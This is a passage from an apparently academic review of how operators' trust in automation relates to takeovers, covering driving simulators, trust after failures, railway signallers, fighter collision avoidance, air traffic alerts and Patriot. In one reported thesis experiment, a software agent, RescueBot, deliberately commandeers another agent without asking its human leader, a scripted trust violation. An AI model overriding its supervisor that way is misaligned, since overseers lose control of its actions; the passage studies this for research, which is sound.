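Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator. The car could steer and control its own speed, and it could complete the route without error, though participants didn't know that. They could switch the automation on or off freely. The simulation paused at intersections, and participants rated their trust, workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100. Since the automation never failed, their takeovers can't have been responses to its mistakes.

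The fitted models differed between drivers:

| Thresholds crossed during the drive | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 |
| Risk only | 3 |
| Trust and risk | 2 |
| Trust and workload | 1 |
| None | 4 |

Trust was involved for nine of the 16 drivers and risk for five. Workload mattered for one, perhaps because the drivers had no second task. Taken at face value, the table suggests that some people switch because of trust and others because of risk, so it would be a mistake to argue for a single cause.

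The evidence for that is weak, though, because construction zones tended to lower trust while raising perceived risk and workload. When all three change together, a threshold in one can easily be mistaken for a threshold in another. The risk question doesn't help much either, because a driver who expects an accident may blame the road rather than the automation. In that case, taking over makes sense only if the driver thinks they would drive through the zone more safely than the automation would.

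The model can also be accurate without predicting when drivers switch. For 13 of the 16 drivers, it was right more than 80 percent of the time about whether the automation was on. But for one of them, it was right 90 percent of the time without predicting a single switch, because that driver stayed in one mode for most of the drive.

For a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half, using the seven drivers whom the model had described well. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four drivers, including one for whom the model predicted all three takeovers, and 67, 41 and 36 percent for the other three. It was 67 and 36 percent for the two drivers whose full-drive models depended on risk alone, and between 82 and 100 percent for the three whose models depended on trust alone. Seven drivers are far too few for a firm conclusion, but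 this result does not support risk as the better predictor.

### What earlier models leave out

Jeevanandam and Jain compare their work with seven earlier models. Three treat reliance as graded by averaging it over people or over time, which hides the switch. Two, including the one by Williams and colleagues, divide both attitudes and reliance into separate levels. The remaining two, by Gao and Lee and by Xu and Dudek, combine continuous attitudes with all-or-nothing reliance, as the 2025 model does.

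The more important difference between these models may be which causes of behaviour they include. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Xu and Dudek's model of a person supervising a robot has no term for risk, and that the experiment used to validate it didn't include risk either. The model infers trust partly from when the supervisor intervenes. It accounts for interventions prompted by a change of task, but it would probably count one prompted by danger as a loss of trust.

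### Trust as one cause among several

Few researchers claim that trust is the only cause of reliance. Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, and most defenders of trust would accept every factor above. They can still argue that trust determines which operators respond to those factors. Suppose one operator has a trust of 60 and another a trust of 30, and both work by hand because each needs a trust of 70 to rely on the system. A busy period lowers that threshold to 50 for both. Only the first operator hands over the task, because only that operator's trust is above the new threshold.

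They can also argue that many experiments lack the conditions under which trust affects behaviour. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that a system's errors affect people's behaviour through trust only when people have a clear choice and something at risk. In the laboratory experiment behind this proposal, some participants were told that poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay. The system's errors affected compliance through trust only in that group. People may follow a system they distrust when being wrong has no consequences for them. Low correlations between trust and behaviour in such tasks would then underestimate how much trust affects what a pilot or a plant operator does.

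The views predict different results for an experiment that changes workload or stakes while keeping the automation's reliability constant. Operators would rate their trust just before and just after each change.

| Possible explanation | What happens when workload rises and trust ratings stay flat |
|---|---|
| Trust against a fixed threshold | Nobody switches |
| Workload lowers the trust required | Operators switch if their trust was just short of the old threshold |
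| Workload acts independently of trust | Operators switch at similar rates whether their trust is high or low |

Separate trials should vary only the stakes, for instance by raising the penalty for the automation's errors. Some operators should also see the automation fail while workload and stakes stay constant. Otherwise, an unchanged trust rating might mean only that the scale was too crude to detect a change.

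Even a good trust scale might miss a two-point fall, which would be enough to make an operator take over if their trust was just above the threshold. Operators whose trust is far above the threshold are therefore the most informative. If they still take over when the stakes rise or the workload drops, a small undetected loss of trust can't be the reason.

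## Does trust fall or does the threshold move? Evidence from failures and recoveries

When an operator takes over after a failure, their trust may have fallen, or the failure may have raised the level of trust they require by reminding them how much harm an error can do. Researchers have measured the fall in trust in some detail but have much less evidence about the threshold.

### The effect of a single failure

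The most detailed figures come from Yang and colleagues' laboratory memory task, in which people chose a picture before and after seeing an automated aid's advice. Each person did this 40 times with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and rated their trust on a slider after every trial. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average changes were:

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
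|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Among people who were right from start to finish, trust rose 1.2 points when the aid agreed with them and fell 3.7 when it didn't, so it took about three correct recommendations to make up for one error. Earlier experiments had found a similar imbalance, but their participants saw only one or two failures among 20 or more successes, and a failure might stand out because it is rare. In the memory task, the least reliable aid was wrong 12 times out of 40, and failures still changed trust more than successes did.

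This doesn't necessarily mean that people overreact to failures. Suppose someone's trust is a running average of how often the aid has been right, and it stands at 75 percent after 20 trials. A success on the next trial raises the average by 25 ÷ 21 = 1.2 points, while a failure lowers it by 75 ÷ 21 = 3.6 points. That is almost exactly the imbalance in the table, even though the average gives every trial equal weight. Trust ratings aren't estimates of reliability, so the match may be a coincidence. Studying people with low trust could test this, because a running average of 25 percent would rise three times as much after a success as it would fall after a failure. If their trust still changed more after failures, that would be better evidence of a bias.

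Trust also seems to fall more when an error does more harm. When people's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their own answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. However, participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the trials may have differed in other ways. People who ignored the advice may already have suspected it was wrong, and so had less reason to be disappointed. An experimenter could rule this out by randomly choosing which of the aid's errors had consequences for the participant.

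If outcome bias is real, an operator whose trust is just above the threshold might take over after an error that happens to cause harm, but not after the same error when it causes none. The cause of that takeover would be hard to identify, since a harmful error could both lower trust and raise the perceived risk of the next error.

### Early and late failures

Researchers disagree about whether a failure damages trust more when it happens early or late. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer simulation of how trust changes in someone supervising autonomous ships. In the simulation, early faults lowered trust more than later faults of the same size. Poornikoo and colleagues then tested part of the model with 30 people. After a malfunction, participants trusted the automation less, thought it less reliable and changed how they monitored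 it. These results support the model's assumption that malfunctions reduce trust, but the finding about early faults comes only from the simulation.

A failure at the first encounter can reduce trust. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust in the second round of a simulated navigation task after a robot had failed once. But two rounds are too few to compare an early failure with a late one.

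In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) placed the period of low reliability at different points in different scenarios. Drops in reliability affected participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy mode. Their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A trust rating collected at the end might therefore partly reflect how much someone had used the autonomy, rather than explain that use.

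Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, criticised the usual practice of measuring trust after the run, partly because people may give too much weight to what happened first or last.

The time of measurement could explain much of the disagreement about early and late failures. A model from Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, makes this easy to see. The model keeps a total of favourable experience and a total of unfavourable experience, and predicts trust as:

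trust = favourable ÷ (favourable + unfavourable)

Suppose an operator begins with 3 units of favourable experience and 2 of unfavourable. Each success adds 1 favourable unit and each failure adds 2 unfavourable units. The system fails once in 20 trials, on either the first or the last:

| Trust, out of 100 | Failure on trial 1 | Failure on trial 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the failure | 60 | 92 |
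| Just after the failure | 43 | 85 |
| After trial 10 | 75 | 87 |
| After trial 20 | 85 | 85 |

The early failure lowers trust by 17 points and the late one by only 7, because by trial 20 the operator has already seen many successes. Experimenters will conclude that early failures are worse if they ask about trust after every trial, but will find no difference if they ask only at the end.

In Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant, a fault lowers trust by the same amount whenever it happens, and the effect then fades, so a final rating will be lowest after a late fault. Studies of failure timing are therefore comparable only if they measured trust at similar points. They should also have given people similar chances to stop using the system, because an operator who abandons it after an early failure misses the later successes that would have restored their trust.

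### People adjust their trust in different ways

Averages also combine people who respond to failures quite differently. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried to separate them with what engineers call a switched linear model. (The paper is unrelated to the 2023 penguin experiment, whose first author was another Williams.) The model predicts trust from a simple equation:

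trust at the next step = *a* × trust now + *b* × performance + *c*

It is "switched" because *a*, *b* and *c* have one set of values when the system is doing better than expected and another when it is doing worse. Trust can therefore rise and fall at different rates, which an ordinary linear model doesn't allow. Further rules keep trust between 0 and 100 percent.

To fit the model, Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants used a slider to set how widely the swarm spread out. A wider spread made the search faster but less likely to confirm a survivor. Participants also solved subtraction problems for extra points. Whenever their trust changed, they reported a rise or fall of five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them. The researchers measured performance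 by comparing how fast the swarm had recently found survivors with its record so far.

The researchers then grouped people by their values of *a*, which determine how quickly trust changes. The table shows roughly how many steps trust takes to move halfway to its eventual level at those values if performance stays constant.

| Group | Share of people | Steps when performance is poor | Steps when performance is good |
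|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 350 | 230 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 60 | 230 |
| Optimistic | 8.1% | 170 | 24 |

Pessimists change their trust about four times as fast when the swarm performs badly as when it performs well, and optimists do the reverse. If this is right, only about a third of people lose trust quickly and gain it slowly.

There are reasons to be cautious about the groups. The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group probably has four people. The pessimistic group also has a negative *b* in both conditions, so in the model a better spell of searching lowers their trust. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of pessimism, and the model may be picking up something other than their reaction to performance.

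Williams and colleagues report that models fitted to the groups predicted trust in a second session better than a single model for everyone, but they compared the largest error in each group. The largest of four errors is usually smaller than the largest of about fifty, even if the model is no better.

In a laboratory task, Chung and Yang had 130 people keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick while an automatic detector warned them of threats in photographs from drones. Participants could accept the detector's result or leave the tracking display to check the photographs themselves. The detector was right between 62 and 70 percent of the time, and participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

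The researchers grouped people by their average trust and by how well the model of favourable and unfavourable experience predicted their ratings. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that the model predicted well, "disbelievers" had consistently low trust, and "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely.

| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Followed the detector without checking |
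|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

The weights are group averages, and they can be compared only within a row because people began with different amounts of prior experience in the model. Across all 130 participants, a failure had more weight than a success (2.57 against 1.64), almost entirely because of the disbelievers, for whom a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success. In the largest group, a failure counted slightly less than a success.

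If a trust threshold controlled behaviour, oscillators should have switched between checking and accepting more often than anyone else. Chung and Yang report only the share of trials on which people accepted the detector's verdict, and oscillators look just like Bayesian decision makers on that measure. The share doesn't show how often anyone switched, but counting the switches in the existing records would be an easy way to test the prediction.

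Chung and Yang cite two studies that found different groups. One divided people by their behaviour into "followers" and "preservers", and the other found a confident group and a skeptical group among people in a takeover situation. Chung and Yang's own three groups had appeared in two earlier studies of more reliable automation, so the pattern repeats, though all these studies used the same kind of clustering.

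### Predicting who will react badly

Chung and Yang also asked whether a questionnaire could predict a person's group. They measured 28 personal characteristics before the task, and seven differed between the groups. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less from automation, and they scored lowest on the expectation that automation will be nearly perfect. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect and a scale called masculinity, which measures belief in distinct gender roles.

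Seven of the 28 comparisons were significant at the usual level, when chance alone would normally produce one or two. But the smallest *p* value was .008, so none would survive a standard correction for 28 tests, which requires about .002. At least some of the seven are probably real, though we can't tell which.

A decision tree using these seven characteristics predicted people's groups with 70 percent accuracy. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. Unlike that guess, the tree did identify some disbelievers and oscillators. But Chung and Yang had chosen the seven characteristics using all 130 people, including those they later used to test it, so the tree would probably do worse with new people.

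### When reliability declines without warning

A decline in performance can reduce an operator's trust only if the operator notices it. A robot driving into a wall is an obvious failure, but an operator may miss an aid's drop from 90 to 85 percent accuracy, because its errors look the same as before and there are just a few more of them.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people notice. In an earlier experiment, 60 participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had got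 worse. Each person completed 12 scenarios covering two starting levels of accuracy and both false alarms and missed scratches.

The researchers fitted curves to these reports and worked out the loss of accuracy at which a participant would have a 50 percent chance of having pressed the button:

| Trials monitored | Loss needed, starting from 75% accuracy | Loss needed, starting from 90% accuracy |
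|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

These are thresholds for detecting a change, not trust thresholds. The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a loss of more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting levels is statistically reliable only at 80 and 100 trials.

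Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more inclined to dismiss early errors as bad luck. That may be true, but a lower threshold doesn't always mean better detection. Their coefficients imply that, by trial 100, a typical participant had a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure if the aid was still 75 percent accurate, and a 9 percent chance if it was still 90 percent accurate. The longer people watch, the more chances they have to report a failure by mistake. These false reports lower the estimated threshold, so they account for part of the apparent sensitivity at 75 percent.

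Chance variation makes such mistakes likely. If errors occur at random, an aid that is 75 percent accurate makes an average of 25 errors in 100 trials, but 29 or 30 would not be unusual. At 90 percent accuracy the average is 10 errors, and 15 would be more surprising. A 5-point drop in accuracy is therefore easier to distinguish from chance when the aid starts out more accurate.

Slow detection of a drop in accuracy can easily be mistaken for a slow change in trust. Suppose a tracker drops from 90 to 80 percent accuracy and, 40 decisions later, an aviator takes over from it. An experimenter who knows when the drop occurred could attribute the delay to slow-changing trust, even if the aviator took over as soon as they noticed the drop. Based on Tan and colleagues' curves, only about 14 percent of people would have noticed such a drop after 20 trials, and 53 percent after 40. Asking operators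 to estimate the system's accuracy as well as rate their trust would distinguish slow detection from slow changes in trust. Working operators may well take longer to notice a drop than these participants, who knew that a decline was possible and had a button for reporting it.

### Repairing trust

After a failure, a system's designers can wait for good performance to restore trust or try to restore it faster. Chung and Yang list the usual strategies as apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises. These are all verbal, so Kroon tested whether a promise would work better if the system also gave up some of its authority.

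Kroon (2025), in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, had 30 people lead a simulated search and rescue mission with two software agents. One, RescueBot, explored independently. The other, HelperBot, took orders from the human. About four minutes in, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking the human, which was meant to damage trust. RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants it also became less assertive, and they got a button that could stop it from requesting HelperBot's assistance. Average trust, out of 100, was:

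| Group | Before the violation | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling after both repair attempts, by 1.4 points with the promise alone and by about 6 with the promise and reduced authority. (The thesis gives 5.9 for the second group, but its averages differ by 6.6.) The difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = .15), but with only 15 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

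The experiment also can't show that the promise was useless, because both groups received one and trust might have fallen further without it. The simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step at the start of the mission to more than a second towards the end, and several participants complained about slow robots. These delays could have lowered trust in both groups regardless of what RescueBot said. The violation may also have been too subtle, since one participant wrote afterwards that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's own decisions.

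Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to withdraw RescueBot's authority at least once, and five of those nine had restored that authority by the end. The group's average trust fell over the same period. If those five people's trust also fell, they handed back control at a lower level of trust than before, perhaps because the mission had become more urgent or because they needed less help themselves. Kroon reports only group averages for trust, so we can't tell whether theirs fell. Kroon also proposed comparing how often people lent HelperBot to RescueBot before and after the violation, but the results don't include that comparison.

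By contrast, *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2022), a Georgia Tech thesis, reports that repair strategies worked in a driving simulation where people could take a robot's advice. The kind of offence might explain the difference, since a robot that gives bad advice has made a mistake, while RescueBot deliberately overrode its leader. The measure of trust might also explain it, because the thesis models trust through behaviour, and people can take advice more often either because they trust the robot more or because they now need less trust to do so.

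There is less evidence on repair after repeated violations. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that researchers have widely studied single robot failures, although robots can fail repeatedly during one interaction. According to Kroon, earlier studies examined repeated promises, but not what happens when the robot keeps them.

Repeated failures don't seem to destroy trust by themselves, at least when little is at stake. In Yang and colleagues' memory task, people whose aid was wrong 12 times out of 40, and who got no apology, still rated their trust in it at an average of 57 out of 100 at the end. Tests of any repair strategy should therefore include a comparison with good performance alone. For example, if an agent promises to improve and then does, people have two reasons to trust it, so the experiment also needs a group in which the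 agent improves without promising anything.

### How to separate changed trust from a changed threshold

Trust fell after failures in every human experiment described here that measured it. Whether the threshold also moves is still unknown. Most of the experiments recorded only trust or only what people did. When researchers recorded both, they usually reported session averages, which can't show the level of trust at which a particular person switched.

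A moving threshold could explain one result in the Georgia Tech thesis. Its model predicted whether people would take the robot's advice, but the predictions became less accurate once the robot made mistakes. That would happen if people needed more trust to take the advice after a mistake, while the model kept the required level fixed. It would also happen if people lost trust at different rates.

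A single takeover can't show whether trust fell or the threshold moved, but researchers can estimate the threshold when an operator has several similar tasks to hand over. Suppose an aviator has five automatic trackers and rates their trust in them at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If the aviator leaves on the three rated 60 or higher and does the work of the other two by hand, the threshold must be between 50 and 60.

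Next, one tracker fails in a way that costs the aviator points. The experimenter collects new ratings and lets the aviator choose again. This time the aviator leaves on only the tracker that had been rated 80. Three explanations fit the same log of takeovers, but they predict different ratings:

| Explanation | Ratings after the failure | Highest rating rejected | Lowest rating accepted | Threshold |
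|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fell | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 60 | Still 50–60 |
| The threshold rose | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 80 | Now 70–80 |
| Both changed | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 70 | Now 60–70 |

The ratings have to come before the choices, since people may adjust a rating to justify what they have just done. Workload and instructions must stay the same throughout. The experimenter would also need to check that all five jobs have similar stakes, and to run many rounds, because a person whose trust is close to the threshold won't choose consistently.

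Operators also need to rate their self-confidence, because it can grow after a failure as they practice working by hand. Under the second account, a pilot whose self-confidence rose from 55 to 75 would produce the results in the second row of the table without any change in how they weigh risk. If the threshold no longer moves when experimenters measure it as trust minus self-confidence, the second account explains the result better than the first.

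Even after the failed tracker is working again and the ratings return to their original values, the aviator may still use only the tracker rated 80. The failure may have permanently raised the threshold, or the aviator may need more trust to switch a tracker on than to leave it on, as in Gao and Lee's model. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by starting the next round with all five trackers on. An aviator whose threshold has risen will switch off the trackers rated 60 and 70, but one who only needs more trust to switch trackers on will leave them running.

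Existing data from Yang and colleagues might allow a rough version of this test. For each trial, the data include people's confidence in their first choice, whether they changed it after seeing the aid's advice, and their trust rating from the trial before. Among trials where the aid disagreed with someone, comparing those soon after an aid error with those after a run of correct advice could show whether people required more trust to follow the advice after the error. The comparison would need no new participants, but the estimates for individuals would be imprecise because each person had only 40 trials and agreed with the aid on many of them.

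## Do trained operators switch as the accounts predict? Evidence from rail, aviation and air defence

Most participants in the experiments so far had used the automation for no more than a few hours. Working operators may have used the same system for years. They also must follow rules and answer to supervisors, and their mistakes can kill people.

### Signallers who work alongside the automation

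Signallers on parts of the British railway have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). It sets the route for each timetabled train and decides which late trains get priority, but it doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects a bad choice can set the route first, disable ARS on one stretch of track or turn it off altogether. Signallers often step in briefly but rarely turn ARS off, generally only in extreme disruption.

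In a field study, researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had at least five years' experience with ARS. The researchers held three sessions at each workstation, always from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m., so that the traffic would be nearly the same each time. Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing:

| Activity | What it included | Average share of time | Range |
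|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to signalling, including short breaks | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | Setting routes or using the ARS keyboard | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Calls and conversations about current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |

One centre also had cameras at level crossings, which took up 3 to 9 percent of its signallers' time.

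Trackerball interventions lasted eight seconds on average. Nine percent of 90 minutes is about 490 seconds, so a typical signaller intervened roughly sixty times, or once every minute and a half. Only one signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

This looks different from the simulated plants, where people mostly spent a whole trial in either automatic or manual control. They had few other choices, whereas a signaller can overrule one decision and leave ARS running. If signallers have a trust threshold, they probably apply it to one train at a time.

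### Trust and intervention on the railway

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Overall trust was neutral, though three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted it. All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but many strongly disagreed that it copes with disruption. Most thought it was less competent than they were.

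These signallers kept ARS on, although the simplest version of the second account predicts that people who are more confident in themselves than in the automation will take over. Perhaps they judged it good enough for routine trains and used the time it saved to deal with the difficult ones. If so, one overall comparison between trust and self-confidence is too crude.

To allow for differences between workstations, the researchers compared each signaller only with the others at the same workstation. They then compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly with "I trust ARS". They also rated ARS better on six other statements, one each about feedback, predictability, reliability and faith in the system, and two about how well they understood it.

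Seven differences out of 19 is more than we would expect by chance, although none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The answers are also correlated, since a signaller who likes ARS will tend to rate it well on everything. The study is decent evidence that trust and intervention are related among working operators, but weaker evidence about which part of trust matters.

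The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. But all the signallers used the same kind of system and agreed that it performs well in normal running, so their answers about its performance could hardly explain why some intervened more than others. Reliability could still matter a great deal if it changed.

Trust had no detectable relation to monitoring. If trust means checking less often, as in Perret and colleagues' model, the more trusting signallers should have watched their screens less. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about, which hints at this pattern. But no signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Signallers may regard some monitoring as part of the job, whatever they think of ARS.

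### Why this correlation can't locate a threshold

Each signaller gave one set of ratings, after 90 minutes and dozens of interventions. The total number of interventions would look the same whether intervention declined steadily as trust rose or signallers applied a sharp threshold to each train, with less trusting signallers falling below it more often. The averages in earlier experiments had the same limitation.

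The direction of cause is also unclear. As with the pump controller, taking over could keep a signaller's trust low by preventing him from seeing what ARS would have done. He might also base his trust rating partly on his memory of how often he had just stepped in.

Three signallers happened to be observed twice. One behaved almost identically both times. Another's two sessions differed, but one included disruption. The third intervened far more in one session than in the other, though he was at the same workstation and trains ran smoothly on both days. His general disposition and years of experience can't explain the difference. He completed only one questionnaire, so it is unknown whether his trust changed between the sessions.

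To find a threshold, researchers would need to ask signallers, just before a train reaches a junction, how confident they are that ARS will route it well. Each session includes sixty interventions, plus all the trains signallers leave alone, so a few sessions might be enough to estimate each signaller's threshold. But the questions would interrupt safety-critical work, so it would be better to ask them during a replay or in a training simulator.

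The researchers also classified the interventions as disuse of the automation. That goes too far, because a signaller who knows something that isn't in the timetable may be right to overrule ARS.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have blacked out under high g-forces or become disoriented. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that pilots can turn the system on or off during operations, so it protects only those who accept it.

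Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that its predecessors on the F-16, six different manual warning systems, often annoyed pilots by warning too early. Some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour didn't change. A writer for the military aviation site Fighter Sweep also remembers nuisance alarms, but says the older system's genuine warnings usually came late or when the aircraft was already very low.

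A pilot who switches off such a warning doesn't necessarily distrust it. The warning may correctly indicate that the ground is close, but the pilot may be flying low on purpose. The warnings are more annoying because they are so rarely needed. If a pilot needs rescuing once in 10,000 flights and gets an unnecessary warning once in ten, there will be about 1,000 unnecessary warnings for every rescue. The pilot will get an unnecessary warning every week or two and may never need rescuing.

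The designers of Auto-GCAS therefore ranked three requirements, from highest priority to lowest: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because the system can't prevent them if pilots have switched it off.

To find out what would count as impeding, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which helped engineers identify pull-ups that came sooner or later than the pilot intended. From these flights the engineers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the earliest automatic pull-up a pilot would accept and the last moment at which a maximum-performance pull-up would still clear the ground. If pilots accept a pull-up no more than 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the budget is 1.5 seconds.

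This is one of the few thresholds in the field that researchers have measured directly. It is based on time rather than trust, and it applies to a single action rather than the decision to use the system. But it shows that designers do not always need to measure people's attitudes to find the point at which they will reject automation.

### What fighter pilots say about trusting it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Its reliability in flight tests also helped, as did two arrow-shaped symbols on the head-up display that move together as a pull-up approaches. Another factor was that the system performs the same wings-level 5-g pull-up that pilots learn to do themselves.

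These are field interviews, so they show what pilots believed had influenced them. The pilots were also part of the programme that developed the system, and may have judged it more favourably than a squadron pilot who had no part in developing it. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons said that pilots did not really like the system at first because it takes full control of the aircraft.

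Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, and reports of lives saved increased their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. Blaming the hardware could protect trust, because a pilot who blames one bad sensor has less reason to doubt the system on other aircraft.

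Documented saves are rare. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. With so few saves, nearly all pilots must learn about them from colleagues or briefings. The equations in the first two accounts update trust from the operator's own experience, so they would predict almost no change in trust for a pilot whose system has never activated. A model of trust in safety equipment that rarely activates needs to include what happened to other people.

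Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, relay one pilot's view that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The pilot was predicting how other pilots would behave, not describing something they had done. The responses of the pilots who blamed faults on hardware suggest a more forgiving reaction to at least some kinds of mistake.

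Pilots could switch Auto-GCAS off, and researchers asked about their trust, but Lyons and colleagues did not count how often pilots switched it off or measure their trust just before they did. The first account fits best, if it includes the drawbacks of unwanted pull-ups. The second fits badly, because an unconscious pilot has no manual skill to compare with the system's. Self-confidence might still matter while pilots are conscious, if those who are sure they will never black out see little reason to put up with any nuisance.

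Pilots have less freedom to override the system once it has begun a pull-up. Testers initially let them override it at any moment, since pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft. That changed because an override of 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so total override would reduce the protection, according to a test team member quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The important decision about reliance therefore comes earlier, when the pilot leaves the system on or turns it off.

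More capable autopilots will make that decision harder. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers fighters whose autopilots carry out tactical manoeuvres while the pilot has to divide attention between other tasks and checking that the autopilot is safe. There seem to be no field data yet that link trust to takeovers in such aircraft, or in crews working with uncrewed vehicles.

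### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have a conflict alert that flashes when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. Many of these alerts are false. If trust in the alert has a threshold, we might expect controllers who see too many false alerts to start ignoring all of them, including the true ones.

In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in operational records of aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts at US centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or took longer to respond. Controllers had often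 changed an aircraft's course before the alert came on.

So controllers didn't apply one level of trust to all alerts. They could check each alert against the radar themselves, which people in Yu and colleagues' glass-inspection task could not do. Someone who can check an alert in a second or two has little reason to reject the whole system, even if it is wrong half the time. The false alerts still took some attention.

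F-16 pilots and controllers both had systems that produced many unwanted alerts, but only the pilots reportedly switched theirs off. A low-flying pilot has less time than a controller to check a warning, and a warning is more distracting in a cockpit. A false alert from the controllers' system also does less damage, because the system doesn't move the aircraft. Given these differences, a false-alarm rate that is tolerable in one job may not be tolerable in another.

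Controllers were free to ignore an alert, but nobody measured their trust. Some may have had little trust in the system but still checked every alert because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. The results count against a simple threshold based on the false-alarm rate. They are compatible with the first account if the stakes justify checking even a poor alert, and with the fourth if controllers check because their training requires it.

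### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aviators.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew interrogated the aircraft for an identification signal and got no response. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, in line with their rules of engagement.

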